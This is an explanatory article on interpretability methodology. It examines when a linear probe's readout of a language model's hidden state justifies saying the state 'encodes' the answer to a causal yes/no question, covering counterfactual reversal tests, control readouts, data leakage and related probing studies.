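# What it takes to say that a hidden state encodes an answer: probe recovery, reversal on counterfactuals, and controls at chance

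## Background: hidden states, probes and causal yes/no questions

Researchers often write that a language model's hidden state "encodes" something, such as the tense of a verb or the answer to a question. A hidden state is a list of numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. The evidence usually comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from those numbers. But "encodes" has no agreed meaning. Some researchers mean only that a suitable program could work out the property from the numbers, while others mean that the model's behaviour depends on it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) explicitly defines the term for answers to yes/no questions about cause and effect. The definition requires that a linear probe recover the answer, that the same probe give the opposite answer on a matched prompt where the opposite is correct, and that comparable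 control readouts stay at chance.

### Hidden states and the output layer

A language model cuts its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the vector at each token position instead of replacing it. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

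h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other token positions. The MLP term, the output of a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 28 layers produces 2,800 hidden states. The length of these vectors depends on the model. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used a small model whose vectors have 2,048 entries. A single entry rarely corresponds to one recognisable concept, so researchers look for directions, meaning weighted sums over all the entries.

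In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at the tenth token depends only on tokens one to ten. The last token of the prompt is therefore the only position whose states can depend on the whole prompt, including the question. The model also produces its next token from this position. Ding and Zhang take all their measurements there.

The output layer turns the final state at that position into a prediction. It holds one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies each row with the hidden state to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a yes/no question one compares two of them, and the token with the higher probability is the spoken answer. Write u(Yes) and u(No) for the two rows of weights. If only these two tokens count, then

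p(Yes) = σ((u(Yes) − u(No)) · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Apart from a rescaling step just before the output layer, the answer the model gives therefore depends on a single weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, and a different weighted sum of the same numbers can give a different result.

### Linear probes

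A linear probe is such a weighted sum, with weights that the researcher chooses. Its formula is that of logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant offset. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 on training items whose correct answer is Yes and close to 0 on those whose answer is No. The language model stays unchanged. After fitting, the probe predicts Yes when p is above 0.5.

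Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and fitting the probe gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The probe then gives the following results on four invented states that were not used in the fitting.

| State | h | w · h + b | p | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| B | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 | No | No |
| C | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
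| D | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes | No |

The probe classifies three of the four states correctly, an accuracy of 0.75. Its decision boundary is a straight line through the plane, and it predicts Yes for every state on one side. With 2,048 numbers per state, the boundary would be a flat surface in 2,048 dimensions. If the output layer's weights for Yes minus its weights for No were (−1, 1), state A would score −1 and the model would answer No, while the probe predicts Yes from the same two numbers.

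The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In that paper, Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. Work on language soon followed, and Barez and colleagues date the method's heyday to 2016–2019.

### Held-out data, and why pairs must stay together

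A probe's accuracy on the items used to fit it is very weak evidence that a hidden state encodes an answer. Ding and Zhang fitted one of their probes on 160 prompts, while each of the model's hidden states contains thousands of numbers. With that many weights and so few examples, a linear probe can usually reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. The relevant measure is accuracy on held-out items, which were not used for fitting. This accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, because a rule that always outputs No scores 0.70 on a set where 70 of 100 correct answers are No.

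When items are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the items into five groups, or folds, fit the probe on four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each fold has been the test set once, then report the average accuracy.

Testing a probe on held-out prompts works only if they are independent of the training prompts, and splitting a counterfactual pair between the two sets breaks that condition. A counterfactual pair is two prompts that differ by a small edit which reverses the correct answer, such as changing "causes" to "prevents". Their hidden states are nearly the same because the prompts share a story, names and sentence structure. If one prompt is in the training set with the label Yes, the probe can learn to associate that story with Yes. It then also predicts Yes for the other prompt in the test set, where the correct answer is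 No.

Yen (2026) ran into this problem in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. The probe was meant to detect whether a passage contradicts what the model already knows, and the data consisted of paired passages, one with the contradiction and one without. At layer 8 of the openly available Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, held-out accuracy was 0.244 with a random split that ignored the pairs and 0.56 when each pair stayed on one side of the split. The lower score comes from the leak between the two sides. It doesn't show that the information is missing, because on a two-way choice, inverting every prediction would raise the accuracy to 0.756.

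Leakage between training and test data can also distort a probe's score. Kirin withdrew the main results of an earlier version of the paper for this reason in November 2026. The task was to tell from hidden states which of two replies a person had preferred. One probe, which used the difference between the two replies' states, fell from 84.5% to 61.5% once both replies in a pair were kept on the same side of the split. Another, which labelled each reply on its own, rose from 21.75% to 54.9%. Because leakage can raise or lower a score, high and low scores are equally suspect until one knows how the author divided the data. Ding and Zhang put both prompts of a pair in the same fold, which prevents this leakage.

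### CLadder and its three kinds of question

Ding and Zhang's main experiments use questions from CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023. According to *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025), CLadder contains 10,112 yes/no questions, spread fairly evenly over three levels of difficulty: whether two things are associated, what would follow from an intervention, and what would have happened if things had been different.

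Each question starts from a formal causal model, a diagram of arrows such as smoking → tar deposits → cancer with probabilities attached. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) separates each item into the causal model, a list that assigns an English word to each variable, and a query. The correct answer depends only on the model and the query, so the words can be changed without affecting it.

CLadder makes use of this by wording its questions in three ways. Take a model with one arrow, from A to B, and nothing else that influences B. B occurs in 10% of cases with A and in 70% of cases without it. Does A make B less likely? The effect is 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, so the answer is Yes. With invented wordings:

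- **Commonsense:** "Watering affects wilting. Of the watered plants 10% wilt, of the others 70%. Does watering make wilting less likely?" The numbers support Yes, and so does everyday knowledge.
- **Anti-commonsense:** "The colour of the gardener's hat affects wilting. Under a green hat 10% of plants wilt, under other hats 70%. Does a green hat make wilting less likely?" The numbers still support Yes. Everyday knowledge would reject it.
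- **Nonsense words:** "Glim affects prand. With glim 10% are prand, without it 70%. Does glim make prand less likely?" Everyday knowledge has nothing to offer here.

Descriptions of the anti-commonsense questions differ slightly. Vamosi reports that their makers replaced one variable at random with an unrelated concept, which produces claims, for example that ear shape affects tar deposits in the lung. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise describes familiar concepts joined by fictional causal relations. Ding and Zhang's standard example is a prompt in which smoking prevents lung cancer, which reverses a known effect instead of inventing a new one.

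The difference affects how to interpret a wrong answer. With a reversed effect, the evidence and everyday knowledge give different answers however the question is phrased, but with an invented effect they differ only when the correct answer is Yes. If the question is whether a green hat makes wilting *more* likely, for example, both give the answer No. Yes is the correct answer for 47.5% of Ding and Zhang's 80 anti-commonsense items, so if those items follow the pattern that Vamosi describes, about half of them may contain no conflict.

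Everyday wording affects scores. Yu and Zhou changed only the variable names in commonsense questions, replacing meaningful names with symbols such as X₁ and X₂. Across five models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on intervention questions fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The same replacement barely changed accuracy on the nonsense-word questions, which contain no familiar vocabulary.

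Those five models answered with their first token, and they scored between 48.8% and 64.8% on the commonsense questions, depending on model and level. Models that write out their reasoning before answering do much better. Vamosi measured 84.16% over the whole benchmark for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Ding and Zhang's spoken answer is also the model's first token, so a wrong answer shows what the model outputs without intermediate steps, and the same model might still answer correctly with them.

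### What "encodes" can mean

When a probe recovers the correct answers to held-out CLadder questions, a researcher may conclude that the hidden state encodes them. At minimum, this means that the state and the answer are statistically dependent. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines encoding this way, as mutual information above some threshold, without mentioning a readout. By that standard, the prompt text already encodes the answer, since the answer follows from it. Alain and Bengio point out that later layers can only preserve or lose information about the input.

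Alain and Bengio's probes were more accurate at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error rate on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the top. The layers had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image data. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion.

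"Encodes" may instead mean that the information is easy to read out, or decodable. Whether it is decodable depends on the kind of probe. Suppose the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) correspond to Yes, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to No. The answer is Yes when the signs agree, but no linear probe can express this rule. The two Yes states require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which add up to b > 0. The two No states require b < 0 by the same addition. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, so Su and Zhang tie decodability to a stated family of readouts and a tolerated error.

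Many readers take the word in an even stronger sense, to mean that the model acts on the information. Su and Zhang give a simple example of a state containing information that the model doesn't use. The state consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe recovers M without error, but M has no influence on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a similar result from work on human vision, in which the category of a seen object was decodable across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find that uses of the word "representation" divide along similar lines in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science.

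Su and Zhang use "encoding" to mean only that information is present. Ding and Zhang require more than linear decodability, but they do not require evidence that the model uses what the probe finds.

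## The three-part definition and the study that stated it

### The wording and what it requires

Ding and Zhang apply their definition of "encodes" to one question at a time. A hidden state encodes the answer if a probe recovers the answer that the prompt's evidence supports, that answer reverses on the other prompt of the counterfactual pair, and two control readouts "sit at chance" on both tests. They call the claim "deliberately narrow". It concerns a gap between what a probe can find and what the model outputs, and they say they do not equate it with human-style understanding.

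In symbols, let x be the prompt, y the answer its evidence supports, and x′ the counterfactual prompt, for which the opposite answer is correct. Write h(x) for the hidden state at the last token of x after one chosen layer, and g(h) for the Yes or No that the probe predicts from it. The three conditions are then:

- Recovery: g(h(x)) = y
- Reversal: g(h(x′)) = not y
- Controls at chance: over many items, neither control readout passes the recovery test or the reversal test more often than a readout without the relevant information would

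The probe's weights w and offset b stay the same for x and x′. If researchers refit the probe for the counterfactual prompts, it might use one direction in the hidden state for x and an unrelated direction for x′.

Recovery and reversal can be tested on a single item, but chance performance can only be measured across many, because on one item a control readout is either right or wrong. A readout that flips a coin for every prompt recovers the answer on half of all items and passes both tests on a quarter, so passing on one item doesn't show that a readout does better than chance. The claim that one hidden state encodes one answer therefore rests partly on evidence about many other items. If the controls do well across the set, no item in it counts as encoded, even if the probe passed both tests on that item.

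Each criterion excludes a different confound. If recovery fails, the probe has found no readable signal for the answer. Reversal tests whether the probe relies on wording. A probe may be right on many prompts about vaccination only because it has learned that such stories usually have the answer Yes. The counterfactual prompt keeps the story but reverses the answer, so this probe predicts Yes again and fails. The controls test whether the probe could succeed just because the hidden state is large. With thousands of numbers, many weighted sums may separate a few dozen prompts by chance. If an arbitrary sum works about as well as the fitted one, the fitted one's success is not evidence that it carries the answer.

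To build the controls, Ding and Zhang start with the differences between paired hidden states, Δh = h(x) − h(x′). The subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts share, such as the story and the names. They stack the differences for all commonsense pairs into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to extract the one, two or four directions that account for most of the variation. The sham control repeats the whole procedure on nonsense-word questions. The random control replaces the fitted directions with the same number of randomly drawn ones.

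### One item through the three checks

Take the prompt in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and suppose the question is "Does smoking prevent lung cancer?" The evidence supports Yes and everyday knowledge supports No. Ding and Zhang report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answers No, while the probe predicts Yes from a hidden state of the same run. (Their illustration of the example has the two answers the other way round, which would fit the question "Does smoking cause lung cancer?")

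As an invented example of the recovery check, suppose the weighted sum w · h(x) + b is 2.2. Then p = σ(2.2) = 0.90, so the probe predicts Yes, which is the answer the evidence requires. The check doesn't use the model's spoken answer, so the hidden state could encode the correct answer whether the model said Yes or No.

The reversal check changes one word of the prompt, so that smoking now causes lung cancer. The question stays the same, but the correct answer becomes No. Running the model on the new prompt gives a new hidden state, and applying the old weights to it might give −1.4, so p = 0.20, the probe predicts No, and the item passes. If the sum had been 1.6 instead, the probe would have predicted Yes for both prompts and failed on the edited one, and its success on the original could have come from anything the two prompts share. A probe that always contradicted everyday knowledge would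 fail in this way. One that had learned everyday knowledge would predict No for both prompts and fail on the original.

If the random control also predicts Yes for the original prompt and No for the edited one, that doesn't count against the item, because a coin flip would do the same one time in four. Over 80 pairs, coin flips should pass both tests about 20 times. If the random control passed on 60, the real probe's success on the smoking question would no longer be evidence that its direction is special.

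The pairs in the main experiment differ from this example. Ding and Zhang's general description includes edits such as "cause" to "prevent", but the experiment pairs the question of whether c causes e with the question of whether e causes c. For smoking, the second question would be whether lung cancer causes smoking. This edit changes the word order of the question and leaves the evidence unchanged. Ding and Zhang list as a limitation that the label the probe learns is partly confounded with the question's format.

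### The looser standard of 2021

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) describes the weaker standard that was usual at the time: a model encodes something if control tasks or baseline models cannot explain the probe's accuracy. A control task gives the probe labels unrelated to the property of interest. A baseline might be the same probe on a network with random weights. The standard requires the real probe to outperform these comparisons by some margin, but it does not require reversal on counterfactuals.

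Li and colleagues also give a formal definition for single statements, such as "the chest is empty". A statement counts as encoded if the classifier's output matches the statement's truth value in the situation the text describes. This definition requires recovery alone, and they compare with baselines only when they interpret the results.

They tested BART and T5, two earlier language models, on texts about beakers of coloured liquid and on a text adventure game. A linear probe had to predict each object's final state from the vectors for the words that name the object. With T5, the probe got every fact right for 75.5% of the beakers and for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects in the game. With a randomly initialised network, the figures were 64.9% and 74.5%. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start of the text gave 62.7% and 74.1%. Comparing the probe with this last baseline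 partly serves as a reversal test, because a probe that only picked up the opening description would be wrong about every beaker that someone later drained. But it doesn't compare two prompts that differ by one small edit.

A probe with 0.95 accuracy whose control reaches 0.70 comfortably meets the older standard, because the control explains only part of the probe's accuracy. If chance is 0.50, the same probe fails the 2026 definition, which requires the control to be at chance, not just well below the probe.

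Li and colleagues also went beyond their definition with a separate experiment on whether the representation influences the output. They took the vectors for one beaker from a text in which someone had emptied it and put them into a text in which someone had emptied a different beaker. After this change, 75.4% of T5's continuations were compatible with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered texts. Ding and Zhang's definition likewise doesn't include their erasure and patching tests.

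### The models, the questions and the gap

Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, so Ding and Zhang used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Seven are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The other two are Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, which brings the total to nine, although the main text gives it as eight. All nine are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to respond to requests.

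For each model, the researchers fitted a probe, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, to hidden states from commonsense questions. In the transfer test on Qwen2.5-7B, the 160 training prompts were 80 questions and their reversed partners. The researchers then froze the probe and applied it to 80 anti-commonsense questions. The change of question type matters because a probe could score high on commonsense questions by learning everyday knowledge instead of the evidence, but it would then give the wrong answer wherever the two conflict.

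The spoken answer comes from the same run of the model, and the gap is the difference between the two accuracies:

Δ = probe accuracy − spoken accuracy

| Model | Probe accuracy | Spoken accuracy | Δ | Share of Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.969 | 0.350 | 0.619 | 0.425 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 0.519 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.988 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0.700 |
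| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.994 | 0.525 | 0.469 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.994 | 0.487 | 0.506 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.925 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.981 | 0.487 | 0.494 | 0.950 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from a separate check by Ding and Zhang, in which the spoken accuracy of three models differs from the figures here by up to 0.025. The probe scores at least 0.969 on every model. Spoken accuracy lies between 0.350 and 0.525 and doesn't rise steadily with size, so the gap between the two stays near 0.5 from the smallest model to the largest. The random-direction readouts score between 0.548 and 0.659.

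The probe scores are from the best of several layers, and Ding and Zhang give two accounts of how they chose that layer. According to the main text, they used only commonsense questions. An appendix lists highest accuracy on the anti-commonsense questions as one criterion, which would let the test items influence the choice. The effect on the scores must be small, because no model scores below 0.919 at layers 8 and 16, which they fixed in advance.

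The probe scores seem to cover both prompts of each pair, because 0.994 matches 159 correct out of 160 but no fraction of 80 (79 of 80 is 0.988). The spoken scores seem to cover only the 80 original questions, because the correct answer is Yes in 47.5% of cases, and it would be Yes in exactly half if each question's opposite-answer partner were also counted. If this is right, Δ compares accuracies over different sets of prompts, and the probe score already combines recovery and reversal. A score of 0.969 is 155 correct predictions out of 160, and five errors can affect at most five pairs, so at least 75 of the 80 pairs would pass both tests even for the weakest model.

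The spoken scores also need careful interpretation. Ding and Zhang write that the spoken answer reverts to common sense when the evidence contradicts it. If all 80 questions contained such a conflict and a model always followed common sense, its accuracy would be 0, not 0.5. If the unusual effects are invented, like the effect of a hat's colour on wilting, following common sense means always answering No, which would give 0.525. But seven of the nine models answered Yes to at least 70% of the questions, and two answered Yes to all 80, which gives their score of 0.475.

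The models don't do much better even when common sense supports the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B's spoken accuracy on the commonsense questions was 0.537. In the tests by Yu and Zhou, the same model averaged 55.8% over the three levels of commonsense questions. The figures support the claim that these models' one-word answers barely follow the evidence. They don't establish the further claim that everyday knowledge pulls the answers away from the evidence, because for most of the models the bias towards one word explains the scores at least as well.

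### Internal signal against spoken answer

Ding and Zhang sort the possible outcomes for an item into a two-by-two table, according to whether the probe recovers the correct answer and whether the model gives it.

| | Spoken answer correct | Spoken answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe recovers the answer** | (a) signal present and expressed | (b) "Causal Tongue-Tie" |
| **Probe does not recover it** | (c) "Causal Parrot" | (d) no signal found |

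The name in cell (c) comes from a 2023 paper by Matej Zečević and colleagues, who argued that language models may repeat causal statements from their training text without reasoning about causes. An ordinary benchmark score counts (a) and (c) as successes and (b) and (d) as failures. The study's main point is that the two kinds of failure are different. In (b), a linear probe can recover the correct answer from the hidden state even though the model outputs the other one, while in (d) the probe can't recover it.

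If both accuracies cover the same items, the gap has a simple meaning in this table. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of items in the four cells. Probe accuracy is a + b and spoken accuracy is a + c, so

Δ = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c.

A gap of zero could therefore occur even with many items in (b), if equally many were in (c). This can't happen with a nearly perfect probe, because hardly any items can fall in (c) or (d). If the Qwen2.5-7B scores are taken at face value, c is at most 0.006 and b is between 0.494 and 0.500. Practically every wrong answer is then counted in (b), the tongue-tie cell, whatever its cause. When DeepSeek-7B answers Yes to everything, almost all of its 42 errors are counted in (b) and almost all of its 38 correct answers in (a), even though it gave the same answer to both groups.

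Ding and Zhang count a model as a whole as showing the effect if its probe accuracy is at least 0.85 and its spoken accuracy is at most 0.60. All nine models qualify, and they still do if the spoken-accuracy threshold moves to 0.55 or 0.65, or the probe-accuracy threshold to 0.80. In the appendix, Ding and Zhang report that eight of nine qualify at a probe-accuracy threshold of 0.90, with the 0.5-billion-parameter model as the exception, though the 0.969 they quote for that model is well above 0.90. The thresholds test for a gap between probe and spoken accuracy but not whether the controls are at chance, so a model can pass them without meeting the definition of encoding.

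### The age of the models

All nine models belong to generations from 2023 and 2024 and had to answer with a single token, so their spoken scores don't show how well current models answer causal questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested older and newer models on 9,866 newly generated CLadder questions. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models in Ding and Zhang's study, scored 52.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% without extended reasoning and 94.7% with it. On CLadder's original anti-commonsense questions, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 95.2%, about the same as on the other question types.

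Accuracy also varied widely by question type, even though the average was near 50%. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 87.6% of questions about the average effect of an intervention, but only 15.4% of those about "explaining away", where learning of one cause makes another less likely. A model guessing at random would score near 50% on both.

High scores on CLadder can also come from surface features of the questions. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features including the first two probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether words such as "increase" or "decrease" occurred. It scored 87% without any language model. Many questions about the effect of an intervention can be answered by comparing two numbers and checking the direction of the question. When Clarke and colleagues deleted probabilities that a correct calculation needs,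 frontier models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. On CounterBench, a separate benchmark of similar design, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%.

These shortcuts also matter for probes, because a linear probe that detects the result of such a comparison would recover many correct answers.

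## First criterion: a probe recovers the answer

When a linear probe gives correct answers on held-out questions, some weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state predicts the answer. This holds for one model, one layer and one kind of question. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such a claim can't be tested until it names all of these. Their definition fixes a model, a location l inside it, a property f of the input and a distribution D of inputs. The model then represents f linearly at l if there are weights W and an offset b such that

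E[loss(W · h(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε

E is the average over prompts x drawn from D, and ε is the maximum error we accept. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the left side is one minus the probe's accuracy. Ding and Zhang's score of 0.994 for Qwen2.5-7B, measured at the last token after layer 8 on anti-commonsense CLadder questions, therefore corresponds to an ε of 0.006.

The choice of property can decide whether a probe succeeds. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when classifying them by whether they belonged to the player about to move. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. Converting it into a colour requires combining whose piece it is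 with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do that, as in the earlier example of two numbers whose signs agree.

Whether the answer is recovered also depends on the readout. Ding and Zhang passed intermediate hidden states to each model's output layer as if they were final states. The best balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on Yes and No questions, was between 0.500 and 0.583 for the nine models. The fitted probes scored above 0.9 on states from the same models.

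### Present but not decodable

In Su and Zhang's weaker sense, a state encodes a property whenever the two are statistically dependent. They prove with a small example that this is not enough for decodability. Let M be a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the state be M². The state gives the size of M but not its sign. Any readout g(M²) produces the same output for M and −M, so its product with M averages to zero, and its expected squared error is

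E[(g(M²) − M)²] = E[g(M²)²] + E[M²] ≥ 1

Always guessing 0 has an error of exactly 1, so no readout of any complexity does better than that guess.

In this example the state has lost the sign of M. Language models almost never lose information about their prompt in this way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer gives different prompts different last-token states, with probability one over its random starting weights. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two identical.

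A last-token state almost always contains the answer in Su and Zhang's sense. The state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the correct answer, so the answer is a function of the state. This is true even for a model with random weights and for questions that no existing model can answer. Recovering the answer with a probe is therefore informative only because the probe has to be simple.

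Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why probes fail. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without an error, but it needs the states at every token position. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, though they leave an efficient method to future work. States can also differ very little. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of last-token states was only 0.001 apart.

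### The copied digit

The gap between what a hidden state contains and what a probe can read from it is clearest for information that is easy to check, such as a digit in the question. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) uses 77 arithmetic word problems to build 137 families of ten versions each, with one or two families per problem. The versions in a family differ only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their hidden states must come from that digit. A probe was tested on whether it could identify the digit from the state at the last prompt token, on problems it had not seen in training.

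Merin ran the test with two probes, both the same kind of classifier. The standard probe received the state of one prompt at a time. The minimal-pair probe received each state minus the average state across the prompt's ten versions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe, about 5,000 training questions | Best single-prompt probe, about 45,000 |
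|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 (mean 0.79) | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 (mean 0.88) | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 (mean 0.85) | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover different layers or, for the two Ouro models, different passes through the same block of layers. The minimal-pair results show that the digit reaches the last token, although a researcher with only the standard probe's results would probably conclude that it doesn't. More training data narrowed the difference but didn't close it. The 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B comes from its last layer, and the score was at most 0.29 at the other layers.

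Suppose, for example, that a weighted sum of the state lies anywhere between −50 and 50 depending on the story, and the digit adds between 0 and 0.9. You can then infer almost nothing about the digit from a sum of 23.4. But if the average over the ten versions of the same story is 23.05, subtracting it leaves 0.35, which comes from the digit alone. Merin's measurements in Qwen2.5-1.5B are consistent with this explanation. Within the directions that the digit affects most, its signal was 0.0009 to 0.0037 times as large as the variation between stories. Replacing the digit with a random word produced a larger change, 0.011 to 0.205, and the standard probe could identify the word 24–74% of the time.

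The minimal-pair probe shows that the digit is present, but it can't read the digit from a new prompt alone because it needs all ten versions of the prompt. In a follow-up, subtracting just one other version gave scores of 0.65 to 0.90. Ding and Zhang use similar pairs for their second criterion, but their recovery scores come from a probe that reads one prompt at a time.

That probe's task is easier than that of Merin's probe because CLadder generates its questions from templates, so the prompts vary much less than ordinary word problems. When Merin used bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", which differ only in their numbers, the standard probe scored 0.96 to 1.00 on both numbers. A near-perfect score on CLadder may therefore be largely due to the uniform wording, and the same probe could do far worse on freely written questions about causes.

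A readout can miss a signal that researchers put there themselves. Su and Zhang added an artificial signal to the 512-number states that an image-recognition network produced for short video clips. Their readout reduced each state to its two main directions of variation, then fitted a linear predictor. It failed to detect the signal even when the signal's correlation with the target reached 0.79, because the reduction had discarded the signal. They add that a readout may also miss information that is present because the readout is too weak or the sample is too small for an effect of that size.

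A model's output may also depend on information that probes can't find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites Nadaf's experiments with function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector steered the output even though three different decoders had failed to read the answer.

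### Reading the question instead of an answer

A successful probe does not show that the model worked anything out. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the word problems, about a nearby park with 43 benches, and varied either the number or a colour word. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe identified the irrelevant digit at 0.96 to 1.00 and the colour at 0.99 to 1.00, again at the last prompt token. Changing the digit altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of families. The model evidently carries information about its input to this position even when the problem doesn't require it.

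Recovering an answer with a probe doesn't show that the model computed it, because the probe may have computed it instead. Take the CLadder-style question about watering and wilting, where 10% of the watered plants wilt and 70% of the others do. Suppose the hidden state contained only copies of these two numbers, p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.70. A probe with weights −1 and +1 would subtract p₁ from p₂ and output 0.60. The positive sign correctly indicates that watering makes wilting less likely, even though the model would only have copied the numbers.

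Merin's remedy is a baseline called the copy ceiling, which is the accuracy the same probe reaches when it predicts the supposed result from a plain code of the inputs, without the language model. Only accuracy above that level shows that the model has combined the inputs. Higher accuracy still doesn't show which value the model computed, because a general mixture of two numbers makes many combinations readable, including their sum and their difference. The four validity checks that Ding and Zhang give for their main result don't include such a baseline, so their probe could be reading information that goes into the answer, such as the order in which the question names the two events, rather than the answer itself.

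A correlated property can mislead a probe in the same way. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies a word's grammatical category. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe may only be recognising the word. The paper proposes predicting the hidden state from a list of known properties instead. If removing grammatical category from the list makes the prediction no worse while the word's identity remains, the state contains nothing about the category beyond what the word already implies. The same method could test whether the correct answer to a CLadder question explains anything about the hidden state beyond what the question's numbers and wording explain.

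### The next word or the final answer

Another rival explanation, for models that write out their reasoning, is that the probe may have found only the next word and not the model's decision. These models name several candidate answers along the way, and just before a name appears, the hidden state must contain whatever the model needs to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by fitting the same kind of probe twice at the same positions, once to predict the candidate about to be written and once to predict the final answer.

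Their main task was a set of artificial puzzles with several named candidates. They used only solutions in which the model reached the correct answer but named a wrong candidate first, and took the hidden state at the token just before that wrong name. At this position, the two targets, the final answer and the next name, always differ. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next name is never the correct answer, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct answer would score 1/(K − 1), and the researchers used this stricter chance level for the next-name target.

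| Model | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe scored 0.732 above chance on the next name and 0.035 above chance on the final answer. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe scored 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after that first appearance, the score had fallen to 0.389.

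The low score for the final answer could mean that the probe was too weak. Han and colleagues tested this by adding the vector for the correct candidate to the hidden states in Qwen3.5-4B. The probe then scored 0.975 at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength, and 0.249 at a thirtieth, compared with 0.221 when nothing was added. So the probe would have detected a fairly faint signal of this form, but this check can't rule out that the model represents its final answer in some other form.

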